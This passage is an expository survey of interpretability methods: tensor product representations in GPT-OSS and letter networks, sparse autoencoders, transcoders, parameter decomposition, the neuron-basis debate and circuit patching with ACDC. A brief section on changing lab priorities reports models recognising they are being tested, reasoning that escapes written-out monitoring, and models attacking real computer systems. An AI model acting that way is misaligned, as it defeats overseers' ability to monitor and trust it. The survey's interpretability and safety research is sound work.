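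When the task was to sort the letters alphabetically, which doesn't require the network to store their original order, bag-of-words roles fit reasonably well. No scheme fit perfectly, and the best one for the standard transformer reached only 0.871. These networks may have had only a rough version of the structure, or used roles that nobody tested.

The method has also failed on some networks. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, where they tested it on recurrent networks that copied lists of digits. One type of network, which read the list in both directions, solved the task only 83% of the time, and none of six role schemes fitted it well. McCoy and colleagues also analyzed four sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. Bag-of-words roles fitted most of these nearly as well as any structured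 scheme, and no scheme fitted the Skip-thought encoder. These failures make the later successes more convincing because they show that the equation cannot fit every representation.

### The full stop at the end of a sentence

Language models don't compress a sentence into one vector for a decoder to use, so McCoy and colleagues applied DISCOVER to the vector at the full stop. This is the first position where a model that processes text from left to right has the whole sentence available, and earlier studies had found sentence-level information there. The analysis covered five layers in each of seven open models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b.

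No ready-made decoder existed, so they trained a six-layer transformer to write out the preceding text word for word from the full-stop vector. Its accuracy was perfect on simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", typically above 85% on lists of three to five nouns, and typically above 50% on sentences with varied grammar. They then gave this decoder vectors from the equation.

On the simple sentences, three roles (subject, verb and object) were enough for perfect accuracy. On the lists, bidirectional roles did about as well as the models' own vectors. A scheme that used the preceding word as each word's role did much worse, even though it had 301 roles compared with 12.

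The varied sentences let McCoy and colleagues compare bidirectional roles, which capture word order, with syntactic roles, which give a word's path to the root of the dependency tree. Bidirectional roles were clearly better, and they remained better when the team retrained the decoder to write out a grammatical tree instead of the sentence. The full stop seems to encode word order more than syntax. This is compatible with the probing results on BERT, since other tokens may carry the syntax, and a decoder can work out a tree from the word order.

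The decoder reconstructed 71% of the varied sentences from the real full-stop vectors of GPT-OSS's middle layer, and 96% from the equation's approximations of those vectors. This is surprising because the decoder had never seen the equation's vectors in training. McCoy and colleagues think the real vectors contain a noisy version of the bidirectional structure, that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, and that the equation supplies a clean copy. They take this as evidence that language models are only approximately symbolic.

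These experiments can show that the structure is present, but not that the language models use it, because the decoder was a new network.

### Six tasks in GPT-OSS

To test use, McCoy and colleagues put the equation's vectors back into a language model. They chose GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and six tasks:

- arithmetic, such as 7 + −6 × 3
- syllogisms, where the model picks the first valid conclusion from a list
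- predicting what a short Python program returns
- turning an active sentence into a passive one
- changing a sentence from the past to the present tense
- turning a statement into a yes/no question

At all 25 layers (counting the initial token vectors as one), they replaced the vectors of every token that varied between prompts with fitted vectors, using a separate fit for each layer. GPT-OSS then generated its answer using these replacements. The analysis took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, so they did it for only one model.

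The role schemes differed in whether a token's vector encodes only that token or also everything before it, and in whether the roles are simple positions or task-specific ones, such as "adjective modifying the object" or "second letter in list x". The most successful scheme used task-specific roles and assumed that each vector encodes its own token and all preceding ones. Each role in this scheme combines the position of the encoded token with that of the token whose vector contains it. In "The spy helped the poet", the vector at *helped* would contain *spy* in the role "subject noun, seen from the verb", and the vector at *poet* would contain it in the role "subject noun, seen from the object noun".

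With this scheme, GPT-OSS did almost as well on the substitute vectors as on its own. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.36 percentage points, on arithmetic. The model's normal accuracy ranged from 76% on syllogisms to above 96% on four of the tasks, so the equation mostly reproduced its overall rate of failure as well as success. Bidirectional roles came close on the three language tasks, and most of the task-specific schemes had more roles, so the comparison between schemes is weaker evidence than the small gap in accuracy. But on syllogisms, the task-specific scheme did better with fewer roles (1,772 against 1,956).

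### Constituent surgery

If an encoding is a sum of filler-role pairs, we can change one pair and leave the others alone. In the toy example, we can replace the subject of "cats chase dogs" by subtracting cats ⊗ subject and adding dogs ⊗ subject:

[1, 1; 1, −1] − [1, 1; 0, 0] + [0, 0; 1, 1] = [0, 0; 2, 0]

Unbinding the result gives *dogs* as the subject and *dogs* as the object. All four numbers changed, although the edit affected only one word.

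Constituent surgery edits a network's activations using an equation that predicts them from symbols and their positions. We take the network's own vector, subtract the equation's prediction for one symbol-position pair, add its prediction for another, and let the network continue from the edited vector. Other methods copy activations from a second input or, like distributed alignment search, train on interventions directly. In constituent surgery, the equation is fitted only to reproduce activations, so a successful edit is an independent check on it.

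The edits worked almost perfectly in the letter networks. In GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the model gave the intended answer 90.3% of the time on average. The table shows some of these edits.

| Task | Edit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Change a number, so that −2 + 3 × −4 becomes −2 + 8 × −4 | 0.978 |
| Arithmetic | Swap two numbers | 0.978 |
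| Python | Change a letter in a list | 0.99 |
| Python | Change which function the program calls | 0.95 |
| Python | Move a letter from one list to the other | 0.950 |
| Tense | Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 0.980 |
| Tense | Move a prepositional phrase in the same way | 0.892 |
| Tense | Move a relative clause in the same way | 0.958 |

Most of these edits changed the vectors of many tokens, since the hypothesis is that later tokens also encode earlier ones. When McCoy and colleagues edited only the word's own vectors, changing a filler still worked almost as well, but changing a role worked much less often. GPT-OSS seems to store what a word is mostly in that word's vectors, and to spread information about where it belongs over the tokens that follow.

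McCoy and colleagues tested whether moving an adjective "from object to subject" changes more than its place in the word order. They used pairs of edits that change word order in the same way but grammar in different ways. For example, moving *popular* to *librarian* takes it from fifth place to eighth in both "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" and "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian". In the first sentence, the adjective moves from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object, whereas in the second it moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. If the edits changed only word order, an edit made for one sentence should work on the other.

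For this pair, the mismatched edits never succeeded, while the matching edits always did. Across the other sentence types, matching edits succeeded at least 94% of the time. Mismatched edits usually failed, but with relative clauses they sometimes worked, up to 61% of the time. So the edits mainly target grammatical structure, with some contribution from word order.

### Combinations the equation has not seen

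The equation can also fit well when the network's representations of the same filler in different roles are unrelated. Suppose every filler and role vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. Every filler-role pair then has its own cell in the matrix, and W can assign each cell an unrelated vector. The equation would still have the form of a TPR, but the vector for *cats* as a subject would have nothing in common with the vector for *cats* as an object.

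To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation without certain pairs, such as the letter C in third place, and tested it on lists that contained them. The network's training data did include these pairs. The test therefore measures how systematic the network's encoding is, not whether the network can handle new combinations, which neural networks often fail to do.

They compared the results with a demanding baseline. Suppose the list is A M C D Q W, and the data used for the fit never included A, C or D in these positions. The fit can still place M, Q and W, leaving three letters for three positions. There are 3! = 6 ways to arrange them, so a guess is right one time in six. With *n* unseen letter-position pairs, the baseline is 1/*n*!, or about 4% for four pairs.

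To check this reasoning, they built two networks whose encodings they knew, one using a true TPR and the other giving every pair its own random vector. The equation fitted both networks on familiar pairs but extended to new pairs only in the first. Testing on new pairs can therefore distinguish between the networks when ordinary approximation accuracy can't.

Most trained networks passed. With several unseen pairs, the fits scored well above the baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of letter task and architecture, in all seven language models' full-stop vectors, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. The exceptions were the standard transformer on interleaving, the first layer of some language models, and arithmetic in GPT-OSS. On the arithmetic examples that McCoy and colleagues used for tuning, accuracy with two unseen pairs was 0.43, below the baseline of 0.5. The equation had reproduced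 GPT-OSS's arithmetic behaviour well on familiar pairs, so the model may encode numbers in different positions less systematically than it encodes words.

Some of the positive results, including those for the full-stop vectors, depended on a penalty during fitting that favors leaving some entries of the filler and role vectors unused. For the three language models in the tuning experiment, the penalty raised accuracy on five-noun lists with five unseen pairs from 0.00 to between 0.86 and 0.90. McCoy and colleagues set the strength of the penalty on one group of unseen pairs and tested on another. A systematic solution exists for these vectors, but the fitting procedure may not find it without the penalty.

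### Learning the roles

In all these experiments, a person had to propose the roles. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) removed this requirement with a method called ROLE. It gives the equation a fixed set of 50 role vectors whose meanings are not specified in advance. A small recurrent network reads the input and assigns each word a weighted mixture of the roles, and a penalty during training pushes each mixture toward a single role.

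One test of ROLE used a network trained on SCAN, an artificial task that translates commands into actions, such as "jump opposite left" into turning left twice and then jumping. The network was right on 98.47% of test commands. Roles based on position from the left, position from the right, both, or place in a tree all gave approximation accuracies below 11%. Wickelroles, the best hand-made scheme, reached 44.00%, while ROLE reached 94.83%.

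Part of this success came from mixing roles. Forcing each word into its single strongest role lowered accuracy to 81.71%, though refitting the rest of the equation to these discrete roles raised it to 92.44%. Soulos and colleagues then examined which words got which roles and wrote a symbolic procedure that predicts these assignments, including for new commands. They also introduced constituent surgery and used it to change the network's output as they had predicted from their analysis.

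ROLE addresses the objection that researchers find only the structure they put in, but it worked on a small network and a fully rule-governed task. For language models, McCoy and colleagues kept to hand-made roles so that they could study how a network encodes structure without the uncertainty of also discovering which structure it encodes.

### How the equation relates to other tools

A single fitted equation can replace several tools that people usually apply separately. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, fitted it to sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" in three language models and three embedding models, which convert text into vectors for tasks such as search. To build a probe for the subject without training one, they undid W, unbound the subject role, and compared the result with each filler vector. These steps are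 all linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe. Its accuracy largely matched that of trained probes. Since the probes for subject and object use the same filler vectors, trained probes for different positions may also rely on the same underlying code.

They also replicated activation patching, which copies an activation from a run on one sentence into a run on another and measures how much the output changes. Using the equation to calculate the difference between the two sentences' activations had almost the same effects as copying real activations, with correlations above 0.999 across layers and positions in all three language models. This is strong evidence that the equation captures the effect of changing a sentence's subject. It captures less of the vectors as a whole. It explained over 90% of the variance in the embedding models, but for the language models we know only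 that it explained more than 60%. Much of the unexplained variance may be unrelated to who did what to whom.

In Othello-GPT, the same idea makes the probes simpler. Linear probes for the board have 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* replaces these directions with a vector for each square, a vector for each state, and a map from the activations to a matrix that binds the two. This probe is 99% accurate with 57.5% of the linear probes' parameters. A larger version, with 64 entries in each square's vector, yields almost exactly the same 192 directions as separately trained linear probes. The square vectors also lie on a curved surface that preserves the order of the rows and columns, although the probe's design doesn't include the board's geometry.

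### What a good fit leaves open

A successful substitution shows that the equation contains all the information the network needs for the task, but the equation may also include structure that the network lacks. For example, bidirectional roles can imitate left-to-right roles if the fit gives the same vector to every role with the same position from the left. Finding the simplest adequate scheme would require removing parts of the equation until accuracy fell, which McCoy and colleagues have not attempted. They also used the same roles at every layer of GPT-OSS, though the layers probably encode different things.

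The fit doesn't identify the method of binding either. Cognitive scientists and engineers have proposed many ways to combine fillers and roles in vectors, known collectively as vector symbolic architectures. Some multiply the filler and role entry by entry, so that (1,0) and (1,1) give (1,0). These products are the diagonal of the tensor product matrix, which W can select. Holographic reduced representations add up the matrix entries along diagonals that wrap around at the edges, which W can also do. All the major schemes are special cases of the same equation, so DISCOVER would succeed with any of them. McCoy and colleagues accept this because their claim concerns the operations the schemes share, which are multiplication to bind a filler to its role and addition to combine the pairs.

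The largest gap is that the equation describes only finished vectors, and these experiments don't show how a network builds them or what it does with them next. Most networks have no component that computes tensor products. The equation also adds a separate contribution from each token, so it has no term for a result such as −6 × 3. GPT-OSS presumably still does much of the calculation while it writes the answer. Smolensky and others showed in 2025 that a transformer could, in principle, use TPRs to learn from examples in its prompt, but they showed this by constructing a model, not by observing a trained one.

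### Binding entities and variables

Another group of studies starts from how models retrieve a bound item. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger used short prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" To answer, a model has to connect each person with the right food and then use *pie* to retrieve *Ann*. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, in which they run the model on two prompts with different pairings, copy an activation from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as a proposed mechanism predicts.

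According to the earlier work they build on, language models gather information about all members of a group at its last entity, which would be *jam* for the first pair and *pie* for the second. In their own tests, the last token position carried the binding information that the model used for retrieval at layers 16 to 18. They then wrote a causal model of retrieval and compared its predicted next-token probabilities with the language model's. This addresses part of what DISCOVER leaves out, but it doesn't give an equation for the vectors.

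In both lines of work, much of the binding information is in the vectors of later tokens. The Python task is relevant to both, because GPT-OSS must track which list belongs to the variable x and which to y. When constituent surgery switched the variable that the program calls its function on, GPT-OSS returned the result for the new variable's list in 96% of cases.

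## Finding a network's units without naming them in advance

A probe needs labels, and role-filler analysis usually needs someone to propose the roles, so both mostly find structure that someone thought to look for. Other methods learn a set of units from unlabelled activations or from the weights, and people work out afterwards what each unit means.

Early results were discouraging for neurons, the obvious choice of unit because the network already has them. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even worse. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In an OpenAI project that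 Cammarata started, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

Superposition would explain these results, since each feature's direction would involve many neurons and each neuron would contribute to many features. Researchers usually look for such directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a second network with one wide hidden layer. We save activation vectors *h* from one place in the original network and train the SAE to rewrite each of them as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The encoder computes a list of strengths *s*, one for each entry, and the decoder turns the strengths back into a vector:

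*s* = ReLU(E*h* + b)

ĥ = D*s* + c

Each column of the matrix D is one dictionary entry, a direction in activation space. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize

‖*h* − ĥ‖² + λ(s₁ + s₂ + …)

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second penalizes the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms. The columns of D normally have length one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the strengths.

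Suppose the activations have two entries and the dictionary has the three directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). Let the rows of E be five times these directions, every entry of b be −8, and c be zero. For *h* = (1.2,1.6), multiplying by E gives (6,8,10), adding b gives (−2,0,2), and the ReLU leaves (0,0,2). The decoder returns 2 × (0.6,0.8) = (1.2,1.6), which equals *h*.

The first two directions could also have rebuilt *h*, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6. With λ = 0.1, that solution has a loss of 0.28, while the solution with one active entry has a loss of 0.20, so training favours the sparser one. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate the strength of every feature. In this example, lowering the strength from 2 to 1.95 reduces the loss to 0.1975. Many newer SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the *k* largest strengths.

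People interpret an entry by looking at the texts on which it is most active and giving it a name. They can also test whether the reconstructions preserve the network's behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test that replaced the activations at one layer of GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as it would have with only 10% of its training compute. An SAE can therefore reconstruct most of a vector and still lose much of the information the network needs to predict text.

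### Imitating a layer with a transcoder

An SAE describes the activations at one point, but not how the network computes them. A transcoder uses the same two equations to predict an MLP layer's output from its input *x*, so its error term is ‖MLP(*x*) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the prediction. Each entry then works a little like a rule that adds a certain direction to the residual stream when the input contains a certain pattern. In a cross-layer transcoder, an entry that reads from one layer can also write to later layers. Researchers use the connections between entries to draw attribution graphs, which trace how information flows toward an output.

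A transcoder can match a layer's outputs without computing them the way the layer does. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a transcoder is much wider than the layer it replaces and often uses a different nonlinear function, so it can carry out computations that the original layer couldn't. In the extreme case, a transcoder could have one entry for every training example, which would reproduce the layer's outputs on all of them but reveal nothing about how the layer works.

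### Do the entries belong to the network?

Real dictionaries show a milder version of this problem, called feature splitting. In a larger dictionary, several narrower entries tend to replace a broad one. Bushnaq and colleagues compared transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 entries on the same small language model. The number of entries in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size, and a check of the entries' directions confirmed that the additional entries came mostly from splitting features rather than finding new ones. The number of units therefore depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses, which makes it weak evidence of how many units the network has.

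Feature absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" along two directions at right angles, and every text about dogs activates both at strength 1. With separate entries for the two features, the penalty on such a text is 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between the two directions reconstructs the same vector with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The SAE will therefore tend to learn this entry for "dog", plus an "animal" entry that is active for cats and horses but inactive for dogs. Anyone who used the "animal" entry to detect animals would miss every dog, although the network represents dogs as animals.

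An SAE's dictionary also varies from one training run to another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on the same MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. Only about 30% of the entries appeared in both dictionaries.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) found evidence in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that enlarging an SAE's dictionary does not eventually reach the smallest units. They trained a second SAE on the dictionary entries of a large SAE. It broke an entry for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the parts it found often resembled entries from a smaller dictionary. Using a smaller dictionary did not solve the problem, because the smaller ones lacked some of the information in the larger ones.

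Barez and colleagues list other failures of SAEs, including duplicate entries and entries that never become active. Dictionaries for untrained networks can also look much like those for trained ones by common measures. And if a network binds fillers to roles, a dictionary may give *cats* as a subject its own entry, which hides that the network built it from a filler and a role. An entry can still point to something that matters, and an intervention can test whether it does, but I can find no good reason to assume that the entries are the network's own units.

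### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights instead of the activations. It writes the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. A 2-by-2 weight matrix shows the idea:

[3, 1; 1, 3] = [2, 2; 2, 2] + [1, −1; −1, 1]

On the input (1,1), the first component gives (4,4) and the second gives (0,0), so we could delete the second without changing the output. On (1,−1), the first gives (0,0) and the second gives (2,−2). No weight in the original matrix is zero, so inspecting the weights one by one wouldn't reveal the split. Each component here has rank one, so it measures the input along one "read" direction and outputs a multiple of one "write" direction.

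*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based version. For each input, the method estimates how much each component matters using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. It then runs the network again with only the top *k* components and adjusts them until the output matches the original. The method takes a lot of computation because every component is as large as the whole network.

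*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) looks for the same kind of components with less computation. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains another network to predict how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. It checks these predictions by removing random amounts of the supposedly unimportant pieces and measuring how much the output changes.

Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, including mechanisms in superposition and ones that didn't line up with single neurons, heads or layers. Researchers also used parameter decomposition to find induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, in a toy transformer, and applied the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2. Toy networks are a good test because we already know their mechanisms, but results on them are only weak evidence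 about whether large networks split as neatly.

### Removing pieces in the worst possible way

Bushnaq and colleagues then developed adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) and applied it to an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The main change is in how VPD tests unimportant pieces. It still removes random amounts of them, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the pieces to withstand it.

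This stricter test rules out some false decompositions. Two pieces might cancel each other, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one changes the output. Both would wrongly appear unimportant in a test that always removes them together. A decomposition with one made-up component per training example would also pass that test, since each component only has to work by itself. VPD's test can leave the components for other examples partly switched on, which would ruin the output.

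VPD split the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. The loss rose to 2.84 when the team removed random amounts of the unimportant pieces, and to 2.94 when they removed those pieces entirely. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training compute, so the important pieces leave out much of what the model learned.

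The result on splitting is more encouraging. The number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted slightly differently from the 10,000 above) as the number available varied eightfold. VPD also needed fewer active units than transcoders for the same loss when each method used its standard training objective, but not when the objectives matched.

Some pieces had clear roles. Across several heads in one attention layer, a query piece and a key piece together directed attention to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced this attention, while removing most other query pieces made little difference. The unit responsible seems to be a pair of pieces spread over the layer, rather than the "previous token head" that researchers usually describe.

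Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one piece by hand. The piece was active on the first character of emoticons, and they changed its write direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces, such as ":o". The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. Fine-tuning on only ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit on the surrounding text, but more on text in general. The team chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted to emoticons, so we shouldn't expect most edits to be this easy.

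The decomposition also breaks under a longer search for damaging removals. The divergence from the original output rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of "unimportant" pieces matter a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness may be an unreasonable requirement, because a search can exploit random noise in parts that the network isn't really using, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

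### The case for returning to neurons

All these methods assume that the network's neurons are poor units. Arora, Wu and colleagues challenged this assumption in January 2026 in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE entries. In October, Cammarata went further and argued that the field had misdiagnosed InceptionV1. Cammarata works at Goodfire, the interpretability company that developed VPD.

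The standard example of superposition was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in that model in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next, as if the network were storing it there for later use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses this combination, and knows of no other published example.

Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, whereas under superposition we would expect more neurons that respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

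This is good evidence that a network can do the task without tangled neurons, but weaker evidence about what tangled them in the original, which had a different architecture. Cammarata also retrained the original design and found that its least legible neurons had come to cover related topics, not arbitrary ones. But *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that SAEs could recover curve detectors in the early layers that weren't apparent from single neurons, and could split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. So neurons may be adequate units in some layers but miss features in others.

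Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition, and *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In one, features lie at right angles to each other but not along the neuron axes. For example, with two neurons and two features along (1,1) and (1,−1), both neurons respond to both features.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Each neuron passes one weighted sum of its input through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Many jobs that seem unrelated have a common origin. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally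 "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations are included.

### Testing the neurons of a language model

In November 2026, Goodfire published more systematic tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues). The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, where a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on each forward pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also traced which parts of the network drive each neuron and which parts use its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

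They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these back into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.
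- A model wrote texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation is the most convincing test because it checks whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's behavior that the rest of the network depends on. The 95% figure is less impressive because, for a neuron that responds to Colorado, a vague description such as "American places" would be enough to tell the passages that activate it from most random ones.

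Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also support the case by examining what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds the token "John" in both cases, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

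### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, counting the neurons each model must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of models without mixture-of-experts layers, larger models needed more neurons per token but a smaller share of their total.

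| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, far above the 7.8% that Goodfire kept. Part of the difference arises because Goodfire's count excludes its model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the test left untouched. Including that expert raises the share of active neurons kept to about 18%, or 12% if we rank all the neurons together and keep only as many as the loss budget requires.

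The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, since they only receive the tokens that the router sends them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Whether this applies to Goodfire's model is unknown.

These results mean that a large model may be hard to understand even if each of its neurons has a describable job. If a single prediction depends on 286,000 neurons, we could have a good description of each one and still be unable to follow the computation. The results don't refute the claim that individual neurons have describable jobs, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

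testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a different concern. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations unlike the training data. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations. It's also unclear whether the results carry over to the leading laboratories' models, whose architectures aren't public.

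### Why two laboratories changed priorities

While this dispute continued, two of the largest interpretability teams stopped treating a full decomposition of a network as their main aim. Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it would work directly on safety problems and measure progress with experiments on current models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes one reason from the announcement, which is that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that act as agents and reason at length. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, also pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet recognises that it is being tested, where adding a direction to the activations worked better than more complex methods.

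Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift toward work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer Claude models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may miss more, which makes it more urgent to monitor their activations. The team also spends more time investigating why models have misbehaved, including cases where they attacked real computer systems. These reasons concern what is most useful now, not whether a full decomposition is possible.

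## Tracing the circuits that carry out a task

Circuit analysis studies how a network's units produce an answer together, not just what each unit responds to. It looks for the units and connections that carry out one task, then tries to work out what each contributes. The units can be attention heads, whole MLP layers, neurons or dictionary entries.

### Patching one run into another

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that most circuit studies follow. Researchers choose a behaviour, write prompts that produce it, and pick a number that measures it. They decide which parts of the network to treat as units. Then they replace the activations of these units, discard the units for which this makes little difference, and try to interpret the rest.

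One example is a prompt about John and Mary going to the store, which breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The language model GPT-2 Small continues it with "John". The usual metric is the model's score for "John" minus its score for "Mary". We pair this clean prompt with a corrupted one in which John gives the milk, so "Mary" becomes the right answer. Suppose the difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one.

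Activation patching runs the network on the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single attention head, with its value from the clean run. The rest of the network then computes as usual. If the difference rises to 2, the patch has recovered

(2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

of the gap between the two runs. A patch that leaves the difference at −1 has recovered nothing.

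Patching can only find the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. These prompts differ only in who gives the milk, so a head that detects that the sentence should end with a name would do the same thing in both runs. Patching that head would have no effect, even if the model couldn't do the task without it.

The direction of a patch also determines what it tests. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the network needs the original. If two heads carry the same information, breaking one may not change the behaviour. Barez and colleagues note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in behaviour.

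Wang and colleagues worked out the circuit for the John and Mary task in 2022, when hardly anyone had analyzed how a language model processes ordinary sentences in this way. Their circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. Some heads detect that "Mary" occurs twice. Others use this to turn the last position's attention away from "Mary", and a final group attends to the remaining name and copies it. The circuit resembles a short program that outputs the name that isn't repeated, but it has backup heads, which start copying the name when researchers disable the heads that normally do so. Researchers now use the task mainly to test newer methods.

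### Automating the search

Conmy and colleagues automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph in which each edge carries one component's output to a later component, and it works backwards from the final output. At each component, it replaces the signal on one incoming edge with the signal from the corrupted run. It then measures how much the network's predictions differ from the original ones using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. If the replacement increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge from the graph. Otherwise, it restores the original signal.

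Researchers tested ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 Small assigns higher probability to endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of that circuit's component types.

ACDC can leave out part of a circuit when several parts do the same job. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. ACDC discards the first head it tests, because the other still produces the answer, and then keeps the second, because removing both would destroy the answer. Which head it keeps therefore depends on the order in which it tests them. The results also depend on the values ACDC uses to replace activations. On two tiny transformers built to run known programs, it did badly with corrupted activations but recovered the circuits perfectly with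 zeros.

ACDC also needs a separate run for every edge it tests. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients:

effect of an edge ≈ (slope of the metric) × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

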